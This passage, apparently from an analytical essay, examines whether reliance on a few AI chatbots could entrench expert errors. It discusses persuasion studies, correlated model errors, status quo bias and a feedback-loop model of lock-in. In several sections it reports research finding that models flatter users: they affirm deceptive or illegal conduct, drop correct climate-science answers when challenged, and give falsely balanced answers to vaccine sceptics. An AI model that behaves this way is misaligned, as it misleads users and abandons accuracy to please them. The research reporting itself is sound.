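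Hackenburg's results weaken this objection. Among participants who initially opposed the position they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. However, the debaters had picked positions they expected to argue persuasively, which may have excluded subjects on which people rarely change their minds.

Vaccines are one such subject, and the survey evidence fits badly with the idea that users adopt official views. KFF found that people who use AI or social media for health information at least weekly are more likely than others to endorse common myths about vaccines. The finding doesn't separate AI from social media, and it is only a correlation. People who already distrust doctors may be more likely to turn to these sources.

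Another objection is that most people are not paying attention. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, the political scientists Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will keep consuming little political news even when AI is widespread, and that changing public opinion durably on a large scale will remain difficult. This is a forecast, but it fits the decay that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, and they add that few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes debating policy with a chatbot. The objection is much weaker for medical advice, because a parent who reads no science news may still ask a chatbot what to feed her baby.

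### Checking the doctor

Some people use AI to question experts, which looks like the opposite of deference. Use.AI, an AI firm with an interest in the answer, surveyed 15,428 people. It reported that 53 per cent now use AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether to agree, and that 46 per cent think credentials carry less weight than they used to (covered by TechSpot).

Independent surveys suggest something milder. Gallup found that 59 per cent of people who use AI for health information do research with it before seeing a doctor, and West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), the press release for the same survey, describes most of this use as a supplement to care. Preparing questions for an appointment is different from disputing the diagnosis. People affected by rare diseases have more reason than most to look beyond their doctors, who may never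 have seen another case. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* reports a survey of 115 of them, in which 78 per cent had never discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. Only 6 per cent thought it more trustworthy than traditional sources, and 39 per cent thought it less so.

Checking a diagnosis with a chatbot can also increase patients' trust in their doctor. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes how a chatbot's explanation can help patients understand and confirm a diagnosis, and so strengthen the physician's authority. Its survey respondents rated their trust in physicians and government health agencies at about 3.8 on average, compared with 3.7 for chatbots and 3.3 for search engines.

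The argument for entrenchment may hold even where checking makes patients more sceptical of their doctors. Suppose that in 2005 an allergist had read about the Israeli children and advised a family to introduce peanut early. A mother who checked this with a chatbot would have learned that the advice contradicted the Academy's, and she might well have followed the Academy. She would have deferred less to her doctor and more to the institution, which was wrong. If models' answers do follow institutional positions (premise 2), checking professionals against models removes some of the variety in individual doctors' advice.

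### How much deference the argument needs

Whether people defer enough to entrench an error depends on how the error would last. For practical advice, such as when to feed a baby peanuts, people only have to follow the model when they ask. Opinions fade within months, but a parent who has forgotten the answer can ask again and get the same one. Shaw and Nave's results make such deference plausible for a large share of users, though their study used puzzles rather than medical questions. The health surveys show that a sizeable minority act without seeing a doctor. This much deference is enough to spread a mistake widely, though specialists could still overturn it, as they did the peanut advice.

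Entrenching an error through public hostility to dissenters would require much more, because many people would have to hold the official view firmly enough to resent anyone who questions it. The only long follow-up found a shift of about two points on a 100-point scale. Such shifts might add up for frequent users over hundreds of conversations, but Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing.

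Deference to AI could do the most damage per person among those who correct errors, since a few dozen grant reviewers may decide whether a trial takes place. None of these experiments set out to test researchers, funders or editors. Shaw and Nave found that participants with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and specialists also know their subject. An allergist would therefore probably accept a chatbot's claims about peanuts less readily than a parent would. But a reviewer judging a proposal outside her speciality has less knowledge to check claims against, so her position is closer to the parent's.

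## How uniform and how institution-bound AI answers are

A chatbot's mistaken advice about peanuts entrenches the mistake more if other chatbots give the same advice. Premise 2 is that models give much the same answers and that those answers follow institutions. The two claims need separate evidence, because models could give the same answers without following any institution, or could give different answers because they follow different institutions.

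### Counting distinct claims

The Copenhagen researchers who warned of a knowledge collapse made the first systematic measurement of how varied models' claims are. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and August 2025. Three were OpenAI's, and the rest were Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen models, which anyone can download. The 155 topics ranged from the Berlin Wall and K-pop to nuclear weapons and same-sex marriage. The researchers put each topic to each model in 200 wordings based on real users' requests, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses. A language model split these into about 70 million claims, and a second program grouped claims that meant the same thing, counting two as the same only if each implied the other. This kept a statement separate from its denial even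 if the two shared most of their words.

To measure epistemic diversity, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use for the variety of species in a sample. *Hill-Shannon diversity* is the exponential of the entropy of the claims:

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the share of all the claims that claim *i* makes up, and *D* is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the actual mixture. It is similar to the effective number of sources, which is expressed as a number of independent sources. Suppose a model's answers about the Berlin Wall contain only four claims, which say that it went up in 1961, that it came down in 1989, that it divided a city, and that guards shot people who tried to cross. If each makes up a quarter of the total, *D* is exactly 4. If one makes up 70 per cent and the others 10 per cent each, *D* falls to about 2.6, because readers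 will mostly see the same claim. If one makes up 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, *D* is about 1.2.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues applied the same procedure to the top 40 Google results for each topic. Google scored 3,110 on average and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so Google's results were 18.7 per cent more varied. The University of Copenhagen's press release for the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), instead says that GPT-5 was at least 18.7 per cent less varied than Google, but with Google as the base the shortfall is 15.7 per cent. Both figures probably understate the gap, because 40 pages represent the web much less completely than hundreds of answers represent a model.

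The trend is more encouraging. Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Retrieval, a form of web search, raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Many chatbots already run this kind of search, so the higher figure is probably closer to what their users get. But retrieval helped most on topics where the search results were varied, and Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit could disappear if text written by models dominates the web.

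Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more of their training text. GPT-5 does not fit this pattern well. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's size, but the model is very probably much larger than the downloadable ones.

The comparison describes what a whole population comes across, which is what matters for entrenchment. If a thousand parents each read a different few pages, some may come across an unusual claim and repeat it to others. The comparison is weak evidence of what one person learns from one search, because hardly anyone reads 40 web pages about K-pop.

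The study is weaker evidence about agreement between models, because it measured the diversity within each model's answers. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) cites work by Liwei Jiang and others which found that models from different families also resemble one another. Neither result shows how often models agree when both are wrong. Measuring that requires questions with known answers. The study also left out Claude and Gemini, and companies have released several generations of models since GPT-5. If diversity has continued to rise, the gap with Google may have closed.

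### Variety of claims and variety of positions

A model's answers can contain many different claims and still support only one position. In 2003 a model might have produced hundreds of distinct statements about peanut allergy, covering symptoms, proteins and emergency treatment, and ended every answer with the Academy's advice. Another might have made far fewer claims but recommended introducing peanut early in half of its answers. The first model would score higher on Hill-Shannon diversity, even though only the second would have given parents an alternative to the Academy's advice. The formula also does not account for whether claims are true, so a model that made up many different facts would score well.

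Peter and colleagues make the related criticism that such studies reveal little about which perspectives survive. They asked models for solutions to climate change, sorted the answers into 48 topics, and compared versions of the same model before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. They write that earlier research most consistently identifies this training as the main cause of narrowing. They do not consider all narrowing harmful, because the same training can make answers more accurate and less abusive.

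There is less evidence on the positions AI models take than on the claims they make, but most of it suggests that they favour mainstream positions. A review by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, concludes that models mostly capture mainstream or socially approved opinions, although they can produce others on request. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found that models predicting Americans' views on climate made unconcerned groups look more concerned than they are and concerned groups look less concerned. t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude* describes an analysis of about 1,500 answers that ChatGPT and Claude gave in 2023 about environmental problems. The models, which are now very old, recommended familiar measures such as emissions taxes and education,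 and never mentioned degrowth, the proposal to deliberately shrink production and consumption.

The mainstream view in AI answers can also be specifically the English-language one. In five of the eight countries that Wright and colleagues checked, the models' claims matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the Wikipedia in the local language. In none of the eight did they match the local-language Wikipedia significantly better.

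### Whether models favour what is already in place

Models give the expert consensus on settled facts when nobody argues with them. Researchers at University College London, working for UNESCO, tested 15 models on climate science and found that they answered about 90 per cent of straightforward questions correctly, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*. This is weak evidence that models defer to experts, because a model that weighed the evidence for itself would give the same answers. To distinguish deference from independent judgment, researchers would need questions on which official guidance was wrong or out of date, as the WHO's was on the airborne spread of COVID-19 in March 2020.

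Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo came closer to separating them in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They kept a policy dilemma the same and changed only which option was already in force. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example in which a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

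The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots gave 28,800 responses. They recommended going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. This preference for existing plans appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate, and two newer models from 2026 showed it too. Only 6.2 per cent of the variation depended on which chatbot answered, so the preference seems to be common across the models.

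Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the models were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course. ScholarPeer points out that 7.5 is an odds ratio and that the models made this recommendation only about twice as often. The rounded percentages give an odds ratio of about 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios and chatbots.

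The result supports premise 2 because existing policies usually have an institution behind them, but there are at least two other explanations for it. One is that models tend to answer "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) studied advice on moral dilemmas. PsyPost reports that the models favoured inaction more than people did and also leaned towards "no", so rewording a question could reverse the advice. A chatbot that answered "no" to both of the staffer's questions would seem to favour whichever policy was in force.

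The other explanation is that models treat the existence of a policy as evidence in its favour. Somebody chose it, perhaps for reasons the question leaves out, and repealing it has costs. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) told models that the "existing" label had been assigned at random and that switching was free. Several of the status quo effects were then small, though the researchers caution that this does not prove there were none. This explanation makes the models look more sensible, but they could still entrench expert error. A model that reasoned this way in 2003 would have supported the peanut advice because experts had chosen it.

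Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the bias in advice on recipes or home heating. Their results on cars suggest that models may also lag behind change. Chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they lived in Norway, where such cars are common, than to users in Canada, according to Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يؤثر في قراراتك.. دراسة تكشف انحيازا خفيا*. In almost every region, though, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people bought them, possibly because the training text was out of date. A lag like this would lengthen *S*, the time a correction takes to spread, unless web search made up for it.

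### False claims from a doctor

Models may also accept a statement because of who seems to have made it. In *The Lancet Digital Health* in early 2026, Mahmud Omar, Eyal Klang and colleagues at Mount Sinai reported giving 20 models text that contained false medical claims. The models accepted about 46 per cent of the false claims in hospital discharge notes and about 9 per cent of those from social media. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the source, because the claims also differed. A made-up instruction among real clinical details is harder to spot than a popular health myth.

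A cleaner comparison is between versions of the prompts that differed only in an added argument. Saying that a senior clinician endorsed the claim raised acceptance slightly, from about 32 to 35 per cent, while saying that everyone believed it reduced acceptance to about 12 per cent. These results are some evidence against the idea that models accept anything that sounds like a consensus.

Models may also accept false claims just because they are in the prompt. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* found that including advice in a question strongly affected models' estimates, even where the status quo effects were small. *When helpfulness backfires* argues that too much emphasis on being helpful can lead models to comply with requests based on false medical information. If so, the models are deferring to the user rather than to the medical profession.

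### The objection from flattery

Researchers call models' tendency to agree excessively with their users *sycophancy*. It seems to arise partly from training on people's ratings, since people rate agreement highly. Sycophancy is a serious objection to premise 2. If a chatbot agrees with a mother who doubts the peanut advice and also with one who believes it, its answers are much less uniform than they look when researchers ask neutral questions.

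Flattery is widespread among AI models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. The Decoder describes a chart from the study with a larger gap, in which humans approved 39 per cent of the time and every model's rate was at least 38 percentage points higher. The two figures probably cover different sets of questions. The study also included three experiments with 2,405 participants, in which a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. Mikel Galar, a computer scientist who commented on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI chatbots reinforce users’ misconceptions by agreeing with them too readily*, called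 the evidence solid but wanted tests on more varied groups of people.

The study bears only indirectly on expert questions, because it measured approval of personal conduct. For example, one user asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park. No institution has a position on that. A model that excuses everyone's behaviour might also still give every parent the same advice about peanuts.

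The UNESCO study did test facts. When users kept disputing correct answers about climate science, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, so they lost more than a third of their correct answers. A journalist tried something similar on the free version of ChatGPT for TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*. He claimed expertise and cited an invented study, but ChatGPT politely kept to the scientific consensus. One person's informal test is much weaker evidence than a study of 15 models, but it suggests that some current products may resist pressure better than average.

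A model can also flatter a user without stating anything false. In an example from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the model replies that there are various theories and the matter is still debated. The model gives this falsely balanced answer only because the user assumed the link was real. According to *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), earlier work had noticed models becoming non-committal with sceptics, but nobody had systematically measured when this happens.

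Chatbots may tailor their answers to users even when the users don't argue. The Nerve reports that the campaign group Global Witness found that answers about climate varied widely with the information the chatbot had about the user, and that people who had expressed doubts about vaccines received climate denial. Answers also vary because companies' products differ, including in their political leanings.

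### When flattery reduces the risk

Flattery can make answers less uniform only if the model can tell what the user thinks. The pregnant patient in the peanut example asked an open question and had no view for the model to agree with. Most people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject are probably in her position, and they will get the standard answer.

Many other users already believe the official advice, and for them flattery strengthens it. If a father asks a chatbot to confirm that his baby should avoid peanuts, the chatbot will tell him he is right, whether it is flattering him or following the Academy.

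That leaves the doubters, who are the people most likely to correct an error. A flattering chatbot might have helped the allergist who had read about the Israeli children by encouraging her to draft a grant proposal, instead of reciting the Academy's position and telling her that the question was settled. In her case, flattery would reduce the risk of entrenchment. But it would have encouraged Duesberg's followers just as readily, and it would not have told the allergist what was wrong with her proposal. A model that agrees with everyone is not a source of information, so its answers do not increase the effective number of sources, however varied they are.

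In most other cases, flattery leaves many people with their own mistakes rather than millions with an institution's mistake. Some people keep a mistake they would have given up if the model had stuck to a correct answer. This may do less to entrench errors among experts, but it leaves more of the public believing false things.

Efforts to stop models flattering users could make entrenchment worse. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* quotes Leona Verdadero, the UNESCO report's lead author, as wanting AI to be a reliable "gatekeeper of the established facts". A company could achieve that by training its models never to depart from the official position, but such models would have dismissed the allergist as well as the climate sceptic. It would be better for models to change their answers in response to evidence but not to insistence. The same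 study suggests that this is still difficult for them. When researchers gave models new evidence and asked whether it supported or contradicted an established claim, even the strongest were right only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

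## Correlated error when many people consult few models

A parent who doubts a chatbot's advice about peanuts can ask a second chatbot. If it gives the same advice, she will probably trust the advice more. But their agreement is weaker evidence if the two chatbots tend to make the same mistakes, which is a separate question from how varied their answers are.

### Why independence matters

The standard argument for asking several advisers is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each adviser has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time.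 *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives a figure of about 94 per cent for 14 such advisers, with a coin toss to break ties.

Unanimity is even more reassuring, as long as errors are independent. When three such advisers give the same answer, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. If the three are copies of one model, their agreement adds nothing and they are right 70 per cent of the time, although the parent sees three matching answers in both cases.

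A person who consults several advisers can learn something from how often they disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will disagree with the others on about 61 per cent of questions, even though the majority is almost never wrong. If 20 models rarely disagree, either the questions are easy or the models share their errors.

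Real advisers are never fully independent. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. Doctors become competent partly by studying the same textbooks, so they also learn the same mistakes, and AI models are trained on much the same text. Dietrich and Spiekermann think the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises, but they defend the weaker claim that larger groups are more reliable.

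### Counting independent sources

Researchers can measure shared error by scoring each source's answers to a long list of questions, with 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The correlation *r* between two sources' scores is 0 if one source's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both get exactly the same questions wrong.

Now take *n* sources that are each right with probability *p*. The share of them that is wrong varies from question to question. If their errors are independent, the variance of that share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows because individual mistakes cancel out. If their errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective number of sources is the size of the independent group that would have this same variance:

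*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three models whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent models. A thousand people whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.2 are equivalent to 1,000/200.8, or about 5, independent people. A million people would also be equivalent to about 5, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*.

Because their errors are already correlated, the thousand people are equivalent to only about 5 independent ones. If they all stopped thinking for themselves and each repeated one of the three models, that effective number would fall to about 1.2. This is a large loss, but much smaller than a fall from a thousand to one.

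The formula assumes that every source is equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. An average *r* can hide how the correlation is distributed. Ten sources that include five identical copies have an average correlation of 0.22, and ten sources that all overlap slightly can have the same average. But the five copies always vote together, so they form a majority whenever one other source agrees with them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also caution that the effective number describes how much information a group contains and does not predict how often its majority will be right.

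### How often models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer. One test had about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, so two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Among the 71 models that took it, wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time. On a second test, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers from 349 models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

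Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. The link between accuracy and shared errors is a problem for the parent, who will probably consult the best models available.

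All of these models predate mid-2025. Hossain and colleagues asked three newer models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, to pick the better of two responses to a prompt. On 400 such pairs, each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors were correlated at 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their combined vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, barely better than using one of them.

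Independence is also of little use without accuracy. On the same 400 pairs, ten judges built from five small, downloadable models had a correlation of only 0.18, making them equivalent to almost four independent judges. But their majority vote was right only 60 per cent of the time, counting ties as wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on factual questions, which is closer to what a parent or patient does with a chatbot than picking the better response. It reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a user would not have known which one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were unanimously wrong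 on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

These studies all need questions with known answers. In 2003 the answer key for a question about peanuts would have come from the Academy, and a model that repeated the Academy's advice would have been marked correct. The studies therefore measure mistakes that experts can already recognise. Where experts themselves are wrong, models that learned from them will probably agree with each other even more.

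Adding more models may not help in such cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) show in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that if several models are trained on a single dataset that happens to contain no examples of some rare group, they can all fail on that group at once, and only more data will reliably fix the problem. Before the LEAP trial, models would have had little evidence to learn from that favoured giving infants peanuts early, so a hundred differently designed models could have given the same bad advice.

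### Forecasters and their models

The correlation of 0.77 in the example above comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro took 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each event. The outcomes were already known, so some models may have seen them in training, but removing the questions suspected of this barely changed the correlation. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3.

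Part of the 0.77 may not reflect mistakes. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will have identical errors on every toss, though neither has made a mistake. Any forecasts of uncertain events share some error of this kind. The gap between models and people is therefore reliable only if the earlier researchers measured human errors the same way, on similar questions.

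Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers. But both were moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so its result is only weak evidence that the models had no influence.

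The timing weakens it further, because the "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onwards, and none of the three models existed that month. The crowd on Metaculus also had little reason to defer to the models, since its average squared error was about half that of the best one. More suggestively, the crowd's errors before ChatGPT already followed much the same pattern across five subject areas as the models' errors. Models may have learned their biases from people, in which case deferring to models would reinforce old mistakes more than it would introduce new ones. Five subject areas are too few to be confident of this.

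In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) simulated what would happen if forecasters deferred completely to AI. In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if a claim proves correct, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the claim's probability. The simulated traders were ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and each question offered one true answer and one false one. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than a single copy, at 70.2 per cent. With 40 copies, the equivalent was still only about 1.5 independent forecasters. Across different families of models the correlation was lower, at 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent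 ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to the stage of training that uses ratings of a model's answers. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Hossain and colleagues found that a different training method slightly lowered the correlation in three small models, so the cause is still uncertain.

The danger is probably smaller in a real market than in the simulation. The simulation's questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the copies err together more than usual. Human traders who consult a chatbot also have their own knowledge, whereas the simulated traders had only the model's.

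### The dispute over what counts as independent

Models could make the same mistakes simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models have nothing in common, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each model gets 5 per cent of the easy questions and 55 per cent of the hard ones wrong, which is 30 per cent overall. If all the questions were equally hard, with the same overall error rate, both models would be wrong on 9 per cent of them. Instead, both are wrong on about 15 per cent, and their errors have a correlation of about 0.3.

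In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), Jo, Garg and Raghavan make this objection to Kim's study, which Garg also worked on. They reanalysed data from the same two tests with a baseline that allowed some questions to be harder than others and some wrong answers to be more tempting. Most of the excess agreement on the first test disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

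The results also depend on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors looked unrelated, because a question they all got wrong just looked hard. The shared errors reappeared when the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. Uniformity is therefore hardest to measure when models really are uniform. Jo and colleagues conclude that the first test cannot settle whether its models share more errors than they should. The second test covers a more varied set of models and does show some excess, which seems to depend on who built the models.

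Hossain and colleagues tried to answer this objection by adjusting for difficulty. The correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed on one set of questions and fell slightly on another. But they measured difficulty by how well small models did, and on the first set, small models' errors had almost no relation to the leading models' errors, so the adjustment could not have removed much of the correlation. According to *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026), models failing together on easy questions is a better sign of dependence.

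If two chatbots give the parent the same wrong answer, she has no second opinion, whether they erred because they trained on the same text or because the question was hard. The cause matters more for deciding whether AI is to blame. If a question is hard for everyone, doctors would have got it wrong too, and a greater variety of models would not help much. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare the errors of models and individual people on the same questions, but the studies above mostly compare models with chance or with one another.

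### When a shared source is worth having

A shared source can still be the better choice if it is accurate enough. Suppose ten patients a year ask ten different doctors the same question. Each doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, so on average two patients a year get wrong advice. If all ten instead ask one model that is right 95 per cent of the time, either all of them get wrong advice or none do, but the average falls to half a patient a year. The model is clearly better as long as each patient's harm is separate.

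The model can do more harm than the doctors if people discover mistakes by disagreeing. Suppose the doctors notice that their advice differs, look into the question, and all give the right advice from the second year onwards. On average they mislead two patients in total. Nobody disagrees with the model when it is wrong, so its error lasts for *T* years. On average it misleads 0.05 × 10 × *T*, or *T*/2, patients, which is more than the doctors mislead if its errors last more than four years.

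This example favours the doctors, because disagreement seldom settles a medical question within a year and real doctors share many of their errors. If all ten follow a guideline that is right 90 per cent of the time, they are also all wrong at the same time, and twice as often as the model. If the errors last equally long, the model is then better whatever the value of *T*. Switching to the model is bad mainly where it replaces advice that varied, and most paediatricians gave the same advice about peanuts in 2003.

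A more accurate shared source can do harm even if people find its errors just as quickly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would often have hired its own first choice. Under fairly mild conditions, an independent first choice is better on average than the second choice from an equally accurate ranking.

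They prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever the other does, even though they make worse hires on average when both use it than when both rank the applicants themselves. This shows that harm is possible, but not that it is common, since a sufficiently accurate algorithm benefits both firms. The result also depends on competition, so it does not apply to a parent asking about peanuts, whose getting the right answer does not stop other parents from getting it too. The theorem fits funders choosing between research projects better.

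In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the dangers of many people relying on few models are smaller than critics suppose. They note that human decision-makers also make correlated errors. Firms that would benefit from an independent assessment can pay for one, and in a model they discuss, this guarantees an overall outcome at least half as good as the best possible. In their simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent assessments chose slightly better applicants than firms using those assessments separately.

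The last two points are less comforting when the experts are wrong. Averaging helps only if the models have different information, so it doesn't correct mistaken advice that all of them learned. A firm profits by hiring a good applicant whom its rivals overlooked, but a parent gains nothing from an independent opinion unless she can tell when it is right. Researchers are more like the firm, because proving the accepted answer wrong can make their careers, as it did for Marshall and Warren, who won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

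## Model-written text counted as new evidence of consensus

Errors that models share could also grow over time, because each new model learns from text that earlier models influenced. If journalists, bloggers and parents publish thousands of pages based on a chatbot's peanut advice, the next model will probably state the advice more confidently, even though nobody has run a trial in the meantime. The advice still has a single source, but thousands of writers now appear to agree on it.

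This is double counting, and it can make a reader too confident. For example, a reader might think a claim is equally likely to be true or false. She then reads about a study whose result was three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she should become 75 per cent sure. If she reads two more articles about the same study and mistakes each for a new study of equal strength, she becomes about 96 per cent sure.

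People double counted evidence long before AI, because reporters copy one another and textbooks cite the same few papers. Language models could make this double counting worse because a few models write a large amount of text, later models learn from it, and readers often cannot tell which pages a model wrote.

### A mathematical model of lock-in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, describes the loop mathematically. A group of people and one AI try to estimate a number, which could be the percentage of high-risk babies who develop a peanut allergy if they eat peanut early. In each round, every person makes her own measurement, which is right on average but contains random error. She tells the AI her best estimate and how confident she is in it. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements.

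The model measures confidence by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate. When pieces of evidence are independent, their precisions add up, so two equally precise measurements together have twice the precision of one. The AI accepts a fraction λ₁ of the precision that each person reports, and each person accepts a fraction λ₂ of the precision that the AI reports. These fractions represent trust, with 1 meaning that the reported precision is accepted in full and 0 meaning that it is ignored.

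People mistakenly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, when it already reflects their own earlier reports. Each person counts those reports again and tells the AI she is more confident, and the AI then counts them a third time.

In a group of one AI and *N* − 1 people, when the AI announces one unit of precision, each person accepts λ₂ of it and includes that in her next report. The AI then accepts λ₁ of each report, so it gets back (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units of its own earlier confidence. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate approaches the truth as measurements accumulate if this number is 1 or less, but that the group settles on a false value if it is more than 1.

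With 100 users and both trust values at 0.09, the number is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. One unit of confidence comes back as 0.81 units, then 0.66, and so on, adding about 4.3 units in total. People are overconfident, but their new measurements eventually outweigh the echoes. If both trust values rise to 0.11, the number becomes 1.21. One unit then grows to 6.7 units after ten trips round the loop and to almost 14,000 after fifty. New measurements arrive at a constant rate, so they cannot outweigh the echoes, and the group keeps whatever belief the first few measurements suggested.

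A "false value" in this theorem is anything other than the exact truth, and the theorem does not give the size of the error. The average of 100 independent measurements typically has a tenth of the error of a single one, so the group might settle permanently on a belief that is almost right. The error would be much larger if the early evidence were biased in one direction. The model assumes that everyone's measurements are right on average, so it leaves out the kind of error that institutions make when they adopt bad advice.

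### Whether the assumptions hold

In the model, nobody notices the loop. Users treat the AI as an objective third party, and its developers treat users' ratings as a source of truth that the AI has not influenced. This seems plausible for most users, since people who had been warned about a biased writing assistant were still swayed by it. But a little suspicion could be enough for the group to reach the truth. If the 100 users noticed part of the problem and lowered their trust in the AI from 0.11 to 0.09, while the AI's trust in them stayed at 0.11, the number would fall to 0.99, which is low enough.

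The assumption about group size matters more. If trust stays the same as the group grows, lock-in becomes easier, and with a billion users it would require trust values of only about 0.00003. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that trust tends to fall as groups grow. They note, for example, that a poll of 5 million people may influence a reader less than a conversation with five friends.

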